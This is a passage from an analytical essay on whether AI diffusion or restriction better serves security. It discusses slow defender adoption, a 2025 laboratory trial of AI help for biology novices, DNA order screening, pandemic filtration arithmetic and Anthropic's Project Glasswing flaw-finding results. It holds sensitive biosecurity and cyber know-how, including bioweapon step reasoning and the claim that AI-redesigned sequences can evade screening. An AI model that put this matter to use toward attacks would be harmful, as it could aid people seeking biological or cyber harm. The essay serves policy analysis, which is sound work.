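Fuzzers only find crashes, and turning a crash into a working break-in used to take scarce skill, so publishing a fuzzer helped a software company with engineers much more than it helped an amateur. Language models can do far more than find crashes, and the intruder who automated most of a break-in in 2025 used one. The fuzzer precedent is still evidence that companies like Google can absorb better tools for finding flaws, and Google has since added language models to its fuzzers. It is much weaker evidence about a town's water plant, which never ran a fuzzer and may not be able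 to install fixes for the flaws that other people's fuzzers find.

### Why defenders start late

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their 2025 essay that organizations adopt new technology slowly, which creates a difficulty for their view of security. Forty percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Factories needed about forty years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings around it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, often for good reason. One widely used program for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

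In the 2026 essay, they write that an attacker doesn't have to go through any of this. A criminal can download a model and use it the same night, and if it fails on nine targets, he can try a tenth. So if organizations adopt AI slowly, many defenders will start using it long after attackers do.

Suppose criminals get a hacking model six months after its developer finishes it, and a hospital needs three years from that same date to buy, test and learn to use the equivalent for defense. The hospital is behind for 30 months. A restriction that doubles the criminals' delay to a year shortens that gap to 24 months, while a program that halves the hospital's adoption time shortens it to 12. In this invented example the adoption program helps the hospital more, but it has to reach every hospital separately, while the restriction covers them all at once.

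The difficulty is smaller when someone else can adopt AI on the defender's behalf. If Microsoft uses a model to find and fix flaws in Windows, a hospital benefits as soon as it installs the update, without using AI itself. The hospital can also keep offline backups and separate its medical devices from its office network, neither of which involves AI. The difficulty remains for the power stations and water plants that Hendrycks and colleagues worry about, which are slow to install updates.

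Adoption in these industries may no longer be slow, but faster adoption doesn't necessarily help. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming part of the core operations of American infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks it brings. A power company can adopt AI to run its grid more cheaply without becoming more secure. It may even become less secure, because each new piece of software can give an intruder another way in.

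### Whether governments have paid for it

Kapoor and Narayanan propose public investment in response. They want experts with AI tools to test the defenses of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which can't afford such help, and they want rewards for people who find flaws in products not made by technology companies. They say none of this will happen automatically. In 2025 they had also recommended incentives for defenders to adopt AI. Their proposal answers the objection only if governments fund it before the attacks begin.

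By the end of 2026, governments had made a small part of that investment. Britain had announced the clearest sums. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on October 24 the government promised another £120 million for its AI Security Institute and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, along with unspecified investment in AI tools that look for flaws in infrastructure. More than half of the £220 million goes to an institute whose main job is testing models, which improves forecasts of what attackers will be able to do but doesn't repair vulnerable systems such as hospital networks. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites while they dealt with critical flaws AI models had found in PHP, a programming language much of the web depends on.

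The United States had more plans to protect its energy system than money to carry them out. The Department of Energy was running a five-year effort to harden energy sites, according to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026), while several grid security bills waited in Congress. The department was also funding research. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes one project that, by the department's own figures, detects and locates threats with 95 percent accuracy, though the program's manager calls such research a long-term undertaking.

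The proposal closest to what Kapoor and Narayanan have in mind is a House bill from September for a $100 million pilot that would give infrastructure operators free access to the most advanced models (Starks 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). The administration had proposed a separate pilot. The country has roughly 50,000 community water systems and 6,000 hospitals, so $100 million would come to about $1,800 each, without counting power companies. That might pay for a fair amount of AI use, but not for the engineer who has to act on the results. The pilot would still be worth having as a test of whether free access helps.

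On December 2 the administration said it was bringing AI developers, chipmakers and infrastructure companies together to prepare for "the inevitable widespread use of SI capabilities, including by cybercriminals" (SI is its term for superintelligence). According to The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026), the administration urged vital industries to upgrade their systems and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Officials who had banned a model in June now described the spread of such capabilities as inevitable, which is the premise of the case for resilience.

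The same day, a senior Democratic aide on the House committee responsible for cybersecurity said the country was seeing "the consequences of deferred investment in security". MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* (2026) reports that she expected the incoming Democratic majority to try to reverse cuts to federal agencies and speed up the hiring of security staff. She said politicians had neglected security because they prefer spending that voters can see, and they can't hold a ribbon-cutting for a software license.

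Kapoor and Narayanan had offered a related explanation in May. Resilience requires Congress, several agencies and thousands of local bodies to act together, while a president can restrict an AI company with an order, and the company bears most of the burden. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect the neglect of resilience to reinforce itself. A government that has not built defenses by the time the next dangerous model appears may find that a crackdown is its only ready response, and if the model is open-weight, the crackdown may come too late.

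## Biological attack: the 2025 laboratory trial and the state of pandemic defenses

Restricting AI models prevents a biological attack only if the models would have given the attackers a skill they lacked. If the attackers lack money or equipment instead, the restriction changes little. Letting the models spread is safe only if some defenses work against a germ nobody has seen before and are in place by the time it appears. Governments have spent little on resilience so far, and a late start would be deadliest in a pandemic.

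David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that people should start by asking why there is so little terrorism, and answered that most people don't want to commit it. Amodei worries about the exceptions. In an essay quoted by Transformer, he warns that renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people", and that if many of them had an easy way to kill millions, one eventually would. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), biological weapons concern him most because they could do great damage and are hard to defend against.

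Computer-based tests suggest that AI has much of the missing knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about why an experiment failed and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on the parts they took, beginners with AI help scored 28 percent, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent on their own. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet on eight sets of biology problems solved on a computer. The models often did better alone than with a beginner in charge, so the beginners were not making full use of them.

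### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do experiments, which is a different skill from answering questions about them. The trial put 153 beginners in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

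The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues had announced in advance that the main result would be the share of each group that completed three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

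Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the result: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Most of the 77 expected AI to help a lot.

| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
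|---|---|---|
| Assumption Hong and colleagues used to plan the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Median virologist's forecast | 40% | 30% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 27% | 12% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 16% | 8% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The bottom row gives only weak support to the case for spreading AI, because it rests on nine successes. If one more person had succeeded in the AI group and one fewer in the other, AI would have come out ahead. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, concedes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with success this rare, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only 36 percent of the time.

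The results for the separate tasks are more informative. In the AI group, 68.8 percent grew the cells, against 55.3 percent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, they combined all the tasks in one statistical model. It estimates that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helped at all is 85.5 percent.

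That estimate covers only one task, and Hong and colleagues chose the method after the main comparison had yielded almost nothing, so it deserves less weight than a planned result. It still makes a very large effect from the 2025 models unlikely. The trial as a whole is consistent both with those models giving a beginner almost no help and with their doubling a small chance of success.

The models used in the trial are also no longer the newest. One of the trial's researchers, in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, counts four leading models released while the participants were still working. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. He would like a new trial about every six months, and thinks finding people who can run them is harder than finding the money.

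### Missing skill or bad advice?

Many biologists attribute the beginners' failures to tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that people get only by doing it. If they are right, a better chatbot won't help much. The participants' opinions fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone work, as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less impressed by it, while people without it became surer that it would have helped.

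But one task began with picking the right materials from a list, which takes no manual skill. Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the AI group who chose correctly, only 12 of whom finished the task. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many had requested wrong items along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started the hands-on work with choices that could have succeeded. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 percent, about twice the 21 percent implied by the original count, so poor advice caused some of the failures that people had blamed on a lack of manual skill.

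Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it is weaker evidence than a second trial would be, because the researchers checked the models' answers, and a beginner with the right answer can still ruin the experiment.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not rely on attackers' inexperience for protection. Olvera argues the opposite in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, because an attacker has to succeed at every step. With even odds at each of seven steps, the chance of completing them all is less than 1 percent. She thinks AI helps substantially with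 only one of the hard steps.

The two arguments are partly about how many steps AI improves. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 50 to 70 percent at each step where it helps, the same factor of 1.4 as in the trial.

| Steps that AI improves, out of seven | Chance that all seven succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| One | 1.1% |
| Three | 2.1% |
| All seven | 8.2% |

Olvera is right that the odds stay poor in every row, but modest help everywhere multiplies them by ten, which would matter if many people were trying. The trial can't show which row is closest to the truth, because the participants skipped some of the hardest parts. Hong and colleagues gave them an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and didn't require them to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to get the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks himself, but he would have more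 than eight weeks.

### People who already know biology

METR's author notes that the trial directly tested only the danger from beginners who get AI help with laboratory work, and that studies of expert teams would be much harder to run. Expert teams are harder to recruit, and it is harder to judge whether a new procedure is dangerous than whether somebody has followed a known one. He still wants researchers to start trying out such studies now.

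Some indirect evidence comes from a document Anthropic published in June 2026 about its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached its threshold for helping people create novel chemical or biological weapons. The two judgments are compatible if the model makes capable people better at what others have already done. Anthropic has an interest in careful wording, and a company's judgment of its own product is not a trial. Still, the 2025 warnings were weaker. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards that year because they could not rule out that their models would help novices.

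Experts who test chatbots for AI companies have given similar accounts. According to SFist, David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that one chatbot answered questions he had not thought to ask. The companies reply that such answers repeat public information and don't enable real harm. Relman's account can't settle the dispute, because nobody compared him with an expert who had only a library.

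If skilled people are the main danger, the identity checks in Superintelligence Strategy are less useful, because a verified virologist with fuller access may be the person the model helps most. The checks would still keep anonymous users from getting that access, and a virologist whose name is on file has more reason not to misuse the model.

### What forecasters make of the risk

Before the trial, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gathered predictions from 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent a year, counting laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median forecast rose to 1.5 percent a year if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Over ten years, the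 chance would be about 3 percent at the lower rate and about 14 percent at the higher one.

Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Yet the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues questioned later that year still gave a similar disaster a median probability of 0.3 percent. They were different people, but the comparison suggests that forecasters gave this condition less weight after it was met than before.

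After learning the result of the laboratory trial, 26 forecasters lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent. When asked to imagine a 2026 trial in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without, they raised it to 0.7 percent. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* sets out a model that is far more sensitive to such evidence. In it, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist rises from 0.1 to 0.6 percent if the share of science undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza rises by only 10 percentage points and a study of how an attack might be carried out also gives worrying results. That would mean about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about two million deaths per epidemic.

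These figures are opinions about events that have almost never happened, from people who had underestimated AI on written tests and overestimated it in the laboratory. They are more useful for comparing measures than for estimating the absolute risk. When the experts in the 2025 study assumed that AI let half of all non-experts make influenza, their median risk estimate rose to 1.25 percent. It fell back to 0.4 percent, undoing about nine tenths of the increase, when they also assumed closed models that are hard to trick and a law requiring DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The first measure restricts AI and the second works without restricting it, so supporters of either approach can cite the result.

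### Screening orders for DNA

A model's advice on making a virus is useless without the genetic material. Laboratories usually order it from companies or print it on a benchtop machine, so governments can require checks at that step. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that makes screening, previously voluntary, a condition of federal research money. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life science must buy from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers, check all but the shortest sequences with software that a federal agency has tested, and report suspicious orders. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved software has not cleared. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding and be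 ineligible for it for up to five years, and there can be consequences for the whole institution.

The policy arrived 15 months late and takes full effect only in October 2027. Private laboratories that take no federal money can still buy DNA from suppliers that don't screen orders. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a company that makes DNA, complains that suppliers who skip screening can win the orders that careful ones turn away. He wants Congress to make the rules binding on everyone, and bills to do so are pending in both chambers. In June, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter asking for such a law, signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The law would regulate the DNA synthesis industry rather than their own.

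王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, describes measured praise from three experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but worries that someone could split an order across several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that it doesn't cover the many machines already in laboratories, and that a person can alter an existing organism without ordering a new one. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change real progress but doubts that the responsible federal agency has the money to carry it out.

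Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity and helped to pay for the laboratory trial. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen, and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would have a 72 percent chance of meeting effective screening. A buyer who knew which suppliers don't screen could avoid screening entirely. They therefore also want enough secrecy about which suppliers screen well that an attacker can't pick the weak ones, though a screening law with no exemptions would do more.

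Foreign suppliers are a harder problem, since the American policy doesn't bind them. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, hopes that access to the American market will lead them to adopt the policy's rules, and notes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

Even perfect coverage would leave a weakness that matters for diffusion, because most screening software looks for resemblance to known pathogens and toxins. Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it keeps a dangerous function but no longer resembles anything on the list. Screening therefore works better against a beginner who copies a known virus than against the skilled groups in Anthropic's warning.

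### Detection, vaccines and stockpiles

Early detection matters a great deal because infections multiply. If each case leads to three others and a round of transmission takes about five days, detecting an outbreak ten days earlier leaves one ninth as many cases to contain.

Many health agencies already test sewage, but mostly for viruses chosen in advance, such as polio and Covid. These tests would miss an unknown virus. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can reveal an unexpected virus, including one that spreads for weeks before anyone feels ill, which makes it one of the few defenses suited to a designed pathogen. But it costs more and detects a new virus only after enough people carry it, so it is far less routine than ordinary testing.

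Vaccines are slower. Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first widely used vaccines that December, which was extremely fast by earlier standards. Moderna settled on its design within days, and nearly all the remaining time went on trials, manufacturing and paperwork. CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, has set a goal of 100 days. AI helps most directly with design, which was already quick, so a better model alone won't meet that goal. Factories that are ready before an outbreak and trials that regulators have already approved in outline would help more.

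The United States is cutting some of its spending on pandemic defenses, while Britain is adding money. In August 2025 the US health department canceled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. SFist also reports cuts to federal biodefense and vacancies in important posts. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to the biosecurity laboratory that the British government announced in October, and that the laboratory will work on vaccines and on keeping AI from helping anyone build a weapon. OpenAI also has a program called Rosalind Biodefense, whose stated purpose, quoted in The Course Correct, is to "advance defensive acceleration in biology". It will take years to find out whether the program leads to anything a hospital can use.

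Amodei's view that biology favors the attacker fits vaccines, which cannot be made until somebody has the virus. It fits respirators, which are tight-fitting masks that filter the air, less well, because people can stock them before anyone knows which virus is coming. In early 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million disposable N95 respirators, while officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion masks. Reusable respirators make stockpiling easier because each person needs only one. At an assumed price of $20 each, buying them for 340 million Americans would have a one-time cost of about $7 billion, plus storage and replacement filters. In the terrorism model's higher-risk case, the expected damage is $120 billion a year. If the model is roughly right, a stockpile that prevented a tenth of that damage would pay for itself within a year.

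### How much clean air would do

Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light remove a virus from the air before anyone breathes it in, without needing cooperation from the people in the room. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American society of ventilation engineers, published a standard for how much clean air a building needs to reduce airborne infection. Owners can ignore it unless a local code adopts it. In Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, filtered air provides much of the protection, and it is fair to ask how much it could provide in reality.

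The reproduction number is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Suppose it is 3, as it was at first for Covid. Suppose that filtration halves transmission, and that 60 percent of people use respirators or similar measures that cut their own chance of infection by 70 percent. Then the reproduction number becomes

3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.6) = 3 × 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.87

and the outbreak shrinks. The result is sensitive to how many people cooperate and to whether the filters are there.

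| Share of people using the measures | With filtration | Without filtration |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| 60% | 0.87 | 1.74 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 1.11 |

With filtration, the outbreak shrinks if just under half the population wears respirators, but without it, even 90 percent is not enough. The calculation understates the benefit of respirators because it leaves out the fact that they catch some of what an infected wearer breathes out. If they cut that by 70 percent too, the reproduction number with filtration and 60 percent uptake would be about 0.5.

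Other assumptions are optimistic. Halving transmission everywhere would require filters in homes as well as in schools and offices. If half of all infections happen at home and filters halve only those that happen elsewhere, the reproduction number with 60 percent uptake is 1.3, and the outbreak grows. People who refuse respirators also tend to spend time with others who refuse them, so the virus could keep spreading in those groups while it died out elsewhere.

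At a reproduction number of 0.87, infections fall slowly, halving about every five rounds of transmission. If an outbreak has 10,000 current infections when the measures begin, the total from then on, including those 10,000, will be about 77,000. If the measures begin two rounds later, the total will be nearly 700,000. Reducing 10,000 infections to one would take about 66 rounds, or eleven months at five days each. People would have to keep cooperating for about as long as the first Covid vaccines took to arrive. A vaccine after 100 days would therefore still matter a great deal, and the filters and respirators would have kept most people uninfected until it came.

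### Pathogens that would escape

The same measures fail against any pathogen with a reproduction number above about 3.4. Influenza's is usually below 2, but measles has one of around 15, which the measures would cut to only about 4.4, or 2.3 if everybody took part. There is a vaccine for measles, but there would be none for a new virus that spread equally well. Filters also do little against germs that travel by touch, food, water or mosquitoes. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so its reproduction number doesn't indicate how many people one release could kill.

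Mirror bacteria are the extreme case. The molecules of life have a handedness, as gloves do, and every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use right-handed ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working toward mirror cells, warned in the journal Science that such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants while escaping much of their immune defenses, which recognize invaders largely by molecular shape. The viruses that normally prey on bacteria would probably not recognize it either.

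Respirators would still stop mirror bacteria, because the fibers trap particles regardless of their molecular handedness. But if the bacteria could live in soil and water with few natural enemies, people could catch them without meeting an infected person, and the calculation above does not include that route. Filtering the air also could not protect crops in open fields. Vaccines and drugs for people might be possible, but it is hard to imagine treating every wild plant and animal.

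The scientists recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would be safe. Buterin expects such calls for restraint to fail eventually, but this one has better prospects than most. The scientists thought the work was at least a decade away and would take great skill and money, so governments would have only a few laboratories to watch. Almost nobody would lose a product or a medicine by waiting. In Toner's terms, making mirror bacteria is still a frontier target, but it will stop being one if AI and cheaper tools bring the work within reach of an ordinary laboratory.

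## Project Glasswing: giving defenders the strongest hacking model first

Unlike people facing a new biological virus, software owners can often fix a weakness before anyone attacks it. In April 2026 Anthropic began a large test of how much that advantage helps, by giving Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than earlier ones at breaking into software, to a group of defenders but not to the public.

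Project Glasswing started on April 7 with twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic. As Mosk recounts in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Anthropic also admitted more than 40 unnamed organizations, offered up to $100 million worth of free use, and added about 150 more organizations in June. Partners could use the model only for defensive work, on their own programs and on open-source software. Anthropic's terms already barred companies controlled from China or Russia.

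Project Glasswing is nonproliferation by a private company, and it is temporary because Anthropic expected its competitors to have similar models soon. The plan depends on defenders using the head start to repair software, so the number of vulnerabilities fixed matters more than the number found.

### What the model found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports the project's first results. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades. Outsiders can't check most of these, because companies keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it. The clearest case is Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

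Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 90.6 percent to be real flaws and 62.4 percent to be high or critical. If the same rates held for the rest, Mythos would have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. The rates for the rest could be lower if the firms started with the most convincing reports, and they don't cover the nearly 17,000 flags that the model rated less serious.

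To break into a program, an intruder needs both a flaw and an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw to make the program do something its owner has forbidden. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the ability to find flaws and the ability to write exploits separately. On a combined score from about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit writing, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of three to thirteen months.

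The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organizations published was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But the partners had also begun to spend much more on searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. As a test of this, Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used data-transfer tool that its maintainers had already searched with several AI scanners. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos mainly raises fewer false alarms and ranks its findings better.

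If that is right, the project did more by withholding the model than by supplying it. Defenders got a lot of free use of a somewhat better tool for finding vulnerabilities, while criminals didn't get a model much better at writing exploits. A hospital supplier that wasn't invited could have done much of the search with a model already on sale.

### How many flaws people have fixed

By May 22, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number. Its policy gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Others were overloaded, and a few asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

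Counts that include minor flaws show what has happened since. Coopersmith (2026) shared the May figures with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the current version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives the November figures.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
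| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share doubled, the backlog tripled because Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day between the two dates and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports came in.

The backlog is probably less alarming than it seems, because many of the reports may not describe real flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic said in October that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate flaws. Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything.

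VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has been auditing Anthropic's records. Its report *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings in September, of which Anthropic's public ledger marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's summary page listed 421 fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) repeated the count in November and found 217 fixes among 37,966 findings.

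Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a fix rate of 0.6 percent, which is too harsh. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspicion the model produced, before anyone has checked it, so the total seems to include thousands of items that no maintainer has seen. The ledger also appears to be out of date, since the summary page had reached 629. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which record to trust, and Anthropic should keep its records consistent if it asks for patience with the program's results.

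Garrity's finding about severity is more damaging. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a project's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that high. The independent reviewers in May had also lowered many ratings. A figure like "10,000 serious flaws" may therefore shrink a good deal once maintainers have reviewed the flaws. VulnCheck's November count also includes 1,654 duplicates. A duplicate can be a real flaw that somebody else reported first, but a maintainer still has to read the report.

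Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, had received 45 reports by November and worked through 34 of them. Nineteen described no vulnerability, and he confirmed six as real but minor. Few projects have had as much scrutiny as curl, so other maintainers may get more useful reports, but they may also have less time to read them.

Flaws get fixed much faster when the code's owners employ engineers. In the spring, business customers used one of Anthropic's public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software. Anthropic says it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems by the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Open-source projects, however, often depend on volunteers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, run with the security firm Trail of Bits, tries to supply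 the missing labor with engineers who check findings before maintainers see them and then help write the patches.

Starting in January 2027, Anthropic also plans to use a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws. If this replaces the 90-day period, maintainers will have a stronger reason to hurry, but attackers will learn sooner about any flaws that slow projects have not fixed.

### Partners compared with other firms

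Other firms were also finding more flaws in 2026, so a rise among the partners doesn't show what access to Mythos added. Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, compared 13 partner firms (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, which could not join. He counted the flaws published for each firm every month from October 2025 to September 2026, then measured how much faster the partners' counts grew after the launch than the Chinese firms' did.

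The gap came to 0.784 on a logarithmic scale. Converting it back gives

e^0.784 ≈ 2.19

or about 120 percent more disclosures than the partners would have made if they had followed the Chinese trend. That is about 36 extra flaws per partner per month, on top of 29 before. The most damaging kinds of flaw rose even faster. When Mosk pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect vanished, as it should.

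Chinese firms are an odd yardstick, because most are much smaller and they publish flaws under different rules. Mosk therefore tried other groups.

| Compared with | Months after the launch | Extra disclosures by partners |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | April to September | about 120% |
| 27 better-known Chinese technology firms | April to September | about 90% |
| 26 large firms outside China | April and May | about 40% |

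The last comparison stops in May because some of the 26 firms may have joined in June. This shorter period may explain much of the difference between 120 and 40 percent, since the monthly estimates against the Chinese firms also began low, at about 27 percent in the first month of access and 68 percent in the second, and grew later. The 26 firms could also use the best publicly available American models, and some may have been among the 40 organizations that Anthropic never named. The 40 percent estimate better indicates what Mythos added for a company that already had good tools, but it covers only two months and is statistically shaky.

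It is also unclear how much of the rise came from Mythos. The partners' own teams went from about 4 published finds per firm per month to 32, as one would expect if they had a powerful new tool. But those finds account for only a third of the total increase, or two fifths on a more generous count. Reports from outsiders tripled, and most outsiders had no access to Mythos. Some of the remaining finds have no named finder, and one partner may have found flaws in another's code, so Mosk's data can't show how much Mythos contributed. Better public models and more attention to famous products may explain a good part of the rise.

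Mosk found no sign that partners fixed reported flaws more slowly, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. He used records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes flaws from researchers to software makers and tracks how long each fix takes. But those records cover only flaws that were eventually fixed and published, so a long queue inside the companies would not appear in them. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so, and afterward they together published about 470 extra flaws a month.

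After the launch, the number of exploited flaws stayed at about 6.5 a month across all the partners, counting attacks within three months of publication. The share of the partners' flaws exploited within a month of publication, about 1.4 percent before the launch, fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. But if a company publishes twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the share halves even though nobody is safer. Mosk makes this point too, and adds that the number of zero-days, flaws that attackers were using before anyone published them, did not fall either.

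So by September Glasswing had not visibly stopped attacks, though attackers had not profited from the extra disclosures either. The counts are small, so Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks on the partners but not a moderate change in either direction. Outside that group, the trend was worse. Google's threat researchers reported in October that disclosures across the industry had more than doubled since January and that the number of flaws under attack had risen similarly, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*.

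Mosk's results suggest that Glasswing also helped companies that weren't invited. Researchers who earn money by reporting flaws in other people's products had to compete with Mythos when they searched the partners' code. Those who had worked only on that code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. Part of the decline may continue an earlier trend. If the launch caused the rest, Glasswing led skilled people to work on software that the model had not reached.

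### When better search helps attackers

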